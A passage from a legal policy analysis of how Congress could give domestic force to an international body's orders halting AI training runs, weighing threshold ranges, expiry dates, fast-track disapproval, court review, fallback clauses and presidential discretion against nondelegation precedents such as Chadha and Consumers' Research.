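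Congress could set a fixed range, such as letting the threshold move only between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. This weakens the nondelegation objection to an automatic or mandatory statute, because Congress itself would have chosen the strictest and loosest rules. A judge could easily enforce the limits, and the hypothetical developer would have known from the start how far the threshold might fall.

A statute that sets a range should also state the range's purpose. In *Consumers' Research*, the word "sufficient" limited what telephone companies pay only because Congress had also made clear what the money was for. Congress could make the purpose of thresholds clear by telling the body to set them at the amount of computation needed to reach a specified level of ability.

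The same opinion also supports letting the number move within the range. Congress had described the subsidised telephone services as "evolving", and the challengers said this let the agency rewrite the programme. Kagan replied that a law guaranteeing a landline in every home would have become obsolete long ago, and that the tests for choosing services stayed the same. A range causes no delay unless the body needs to go outside it. A range does not help with an order to pause a run because of "worrisome" behaviour, since Congress cannot put a number on that.

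An expiry date does the most for accountability, because it requires a halt's supporters to win the votes to continue it. Without one, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to end a halt by statute if the President wanted to keep it. If each order lapsed after 90 days unless Congress renewed it, supporters would need a majority in both houses, and either house could end the halt by doing nothing. Each house would lawfully regain much of the power it lost in *Chadha*. The Court said in that case that Congress may put time limits on the powers it grants, and quoted Madison's prediction that legislators would limit doubtful laws so "as to require renewal instead of repeal".

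A 90-day expiry date on each order does not delay the start of a halt, but other governments would worry every 90 days that the United States was about to drop out. The developer could also save its half-trained model and wait for the order to expire. A five-year limit on the whole statute would worry other governments less but give voters less control over any particular order.

Congress could answer the complaint about the developer's rights by requiring a judge to hear the company within, say, 14 days of the halt and to check the FLOP count and whether the order fell within the permitted range. This would not slow the halt, but Congress would have to decide what happens if the developer wins and the government appeals. The hypothetical run needs only four more weeks, so if the judge let it resume, it would probably finish before the appeal was decided. If the chips had to stay idle during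 the appeal, Congress could compensate a developer that ultimately won. Compensating a small company would be cheap, because a hundred H100s cost about $3 million at 2025 prices and a few weeks of their use is worth only a fraction of that.

Congress could also give domestic force only to orders that the American delegate had voted for. This answers the sovereignty objection, since other countries could not impose a limit that the United States had opposed. It also helps in court, because the law's defenders could describe the order as a result of the President's diplomacy.

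Requiring an American vote causes delay when the matter is urgent. In both drafts, the Director-General can change a threshold alone for 30 days, before the council votes. If Tuesday's change were one of these, it would not bind the hypothetical developer until the council approved it. The developer needs only 28 days to finish, so it could finish before the change bound it. The requirement also makes it easier for a President to use the body to get around Congress, unless Congress can instruct the delegate, a power it gave the health secretary for psychotropic drugs.

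Severability and fallback clauses limit the damage if an objection succeeds in court, though they do not answer any of the objections. Under a severability clause, judges are meant to keep the rest of an Act if they strike down part of it. A fallback clause puts another rule in place, as the trade-panel law does by letting the President accept panel decisions. If a court struck down an automatic halt statute, a fallback would let the President reissue every current halt the same day. Without one, American developers could resume training while the country was still obliged to other governments to enforce the halts. Congress could also state that the President's power ends if a court removes the limits on it, which would prevent a repeat of what happened in *Chadha*. However, a fallback may make judges more willing to strike down a rule because they know another will replace it.

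Fast-track disapproval is the lawful replacement for the congressional veto. Congress sets rules in advance that limit debate and stop a committee from blocking the measure, so both houses vote within days on a resolution against the halt. The resolution then goes to the President. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 works this way for federal agencies' rules. The procedure partly answers McGinnis's complaint that Congress is too busy to correct an international body's mistakes. But a President who had just ordered a halt would veto a resolution against it, so the procedure would mostly help Congress cancel an earlier administration's orders.

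Fast-track disapproval adds no delay if the halt applies while Congress decides. Congress could instead require each order to be submitted to it before taking effect, which the Court accepts. In *Chadha*, the Court pointed to a 1934 law that sent new court rules to Congress first, and Congress used that procedure in 1973 to delay proposed rules of evidence. For AI training, the wait could defeat the purpose of the halt. In ten days the invented developer would complete another 18 per cent of its run, and a company with 10,000 chips would have finished on the first day.

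### What other governments could rely on

American judges would probably find the discretionary statute easiest to uphold and the automatic one hardest. A foreign government that wants to be sure American training will stop would most want the automatic statute and least want the discretionary one. A trigger partly avoids this conflict because it can be both fast and fairly safe in court, but it works only for decisions that Congress predicted.

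One reason to accept a less certain halt is that a statute does little for other countries if a court strikes it down. Congress might not learn whether an automatic statute was valid until the first important halt, when a rich developer would have a strong reason to sue. Other governments might prefer relying on an American President who nearly always signs to relying on an automatic rule that a court could strike down during a crisis.

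The delay could also be short compared with the time that checking takes. Scher and colleagues suggest placing chip clusters where inspectors could reach them within 12 hours from an international airport, so an official who signed within a few hours would add little. They also accept some dependence on politics. Their agreement would let countries keep their AI chips, although a government that broke its promise could then move quickly towards superintelligence, and they expect strong monitoring and "political will for enforcement" to be enough. They want the restrictions to last for decades if necessary, and voters may support a halt for longer if a person they elected has to approve it. Since they would introduce their agreement in stages, starting with transparency, Congress could begin with a discretionary statute and tighten it later.

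The main argument against accepting the delay is that a President who can order a halt in a day can also reverse it that quickly. President Trump raised and lowered the 2025 tariffs and exempted goods such as beef and coffee. If he treated halts the same way, China would have little reason to trust them. China could also write the same discretion into its own law, and then each country would have a reason to keep a training run ready in case the other refused to halt. Inspectors would notice a refusal immediately, but that would help little if a large cluster can finish the run the same day.

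This argument is much stronger for large clusters than for small ones, so Congress could treat them differently. For small developers, a day's wait for the President's signature does little harm. For clusters above a certain size, Congress could provide that any order from the body stops the run for seven days, whatever new limit the body has chosen. The run could then restart unless the President signed his own order. Congress would have fixed the entire temporary rule in advance, as it did with the import ban in *The Brig Aurora*, and the body would decide only when the seven days began. A critic could still object that this timing is a policy choice. The body could also stop the same company repeatedly, so Congress would have to limit how often the freeze could apply to any one run.
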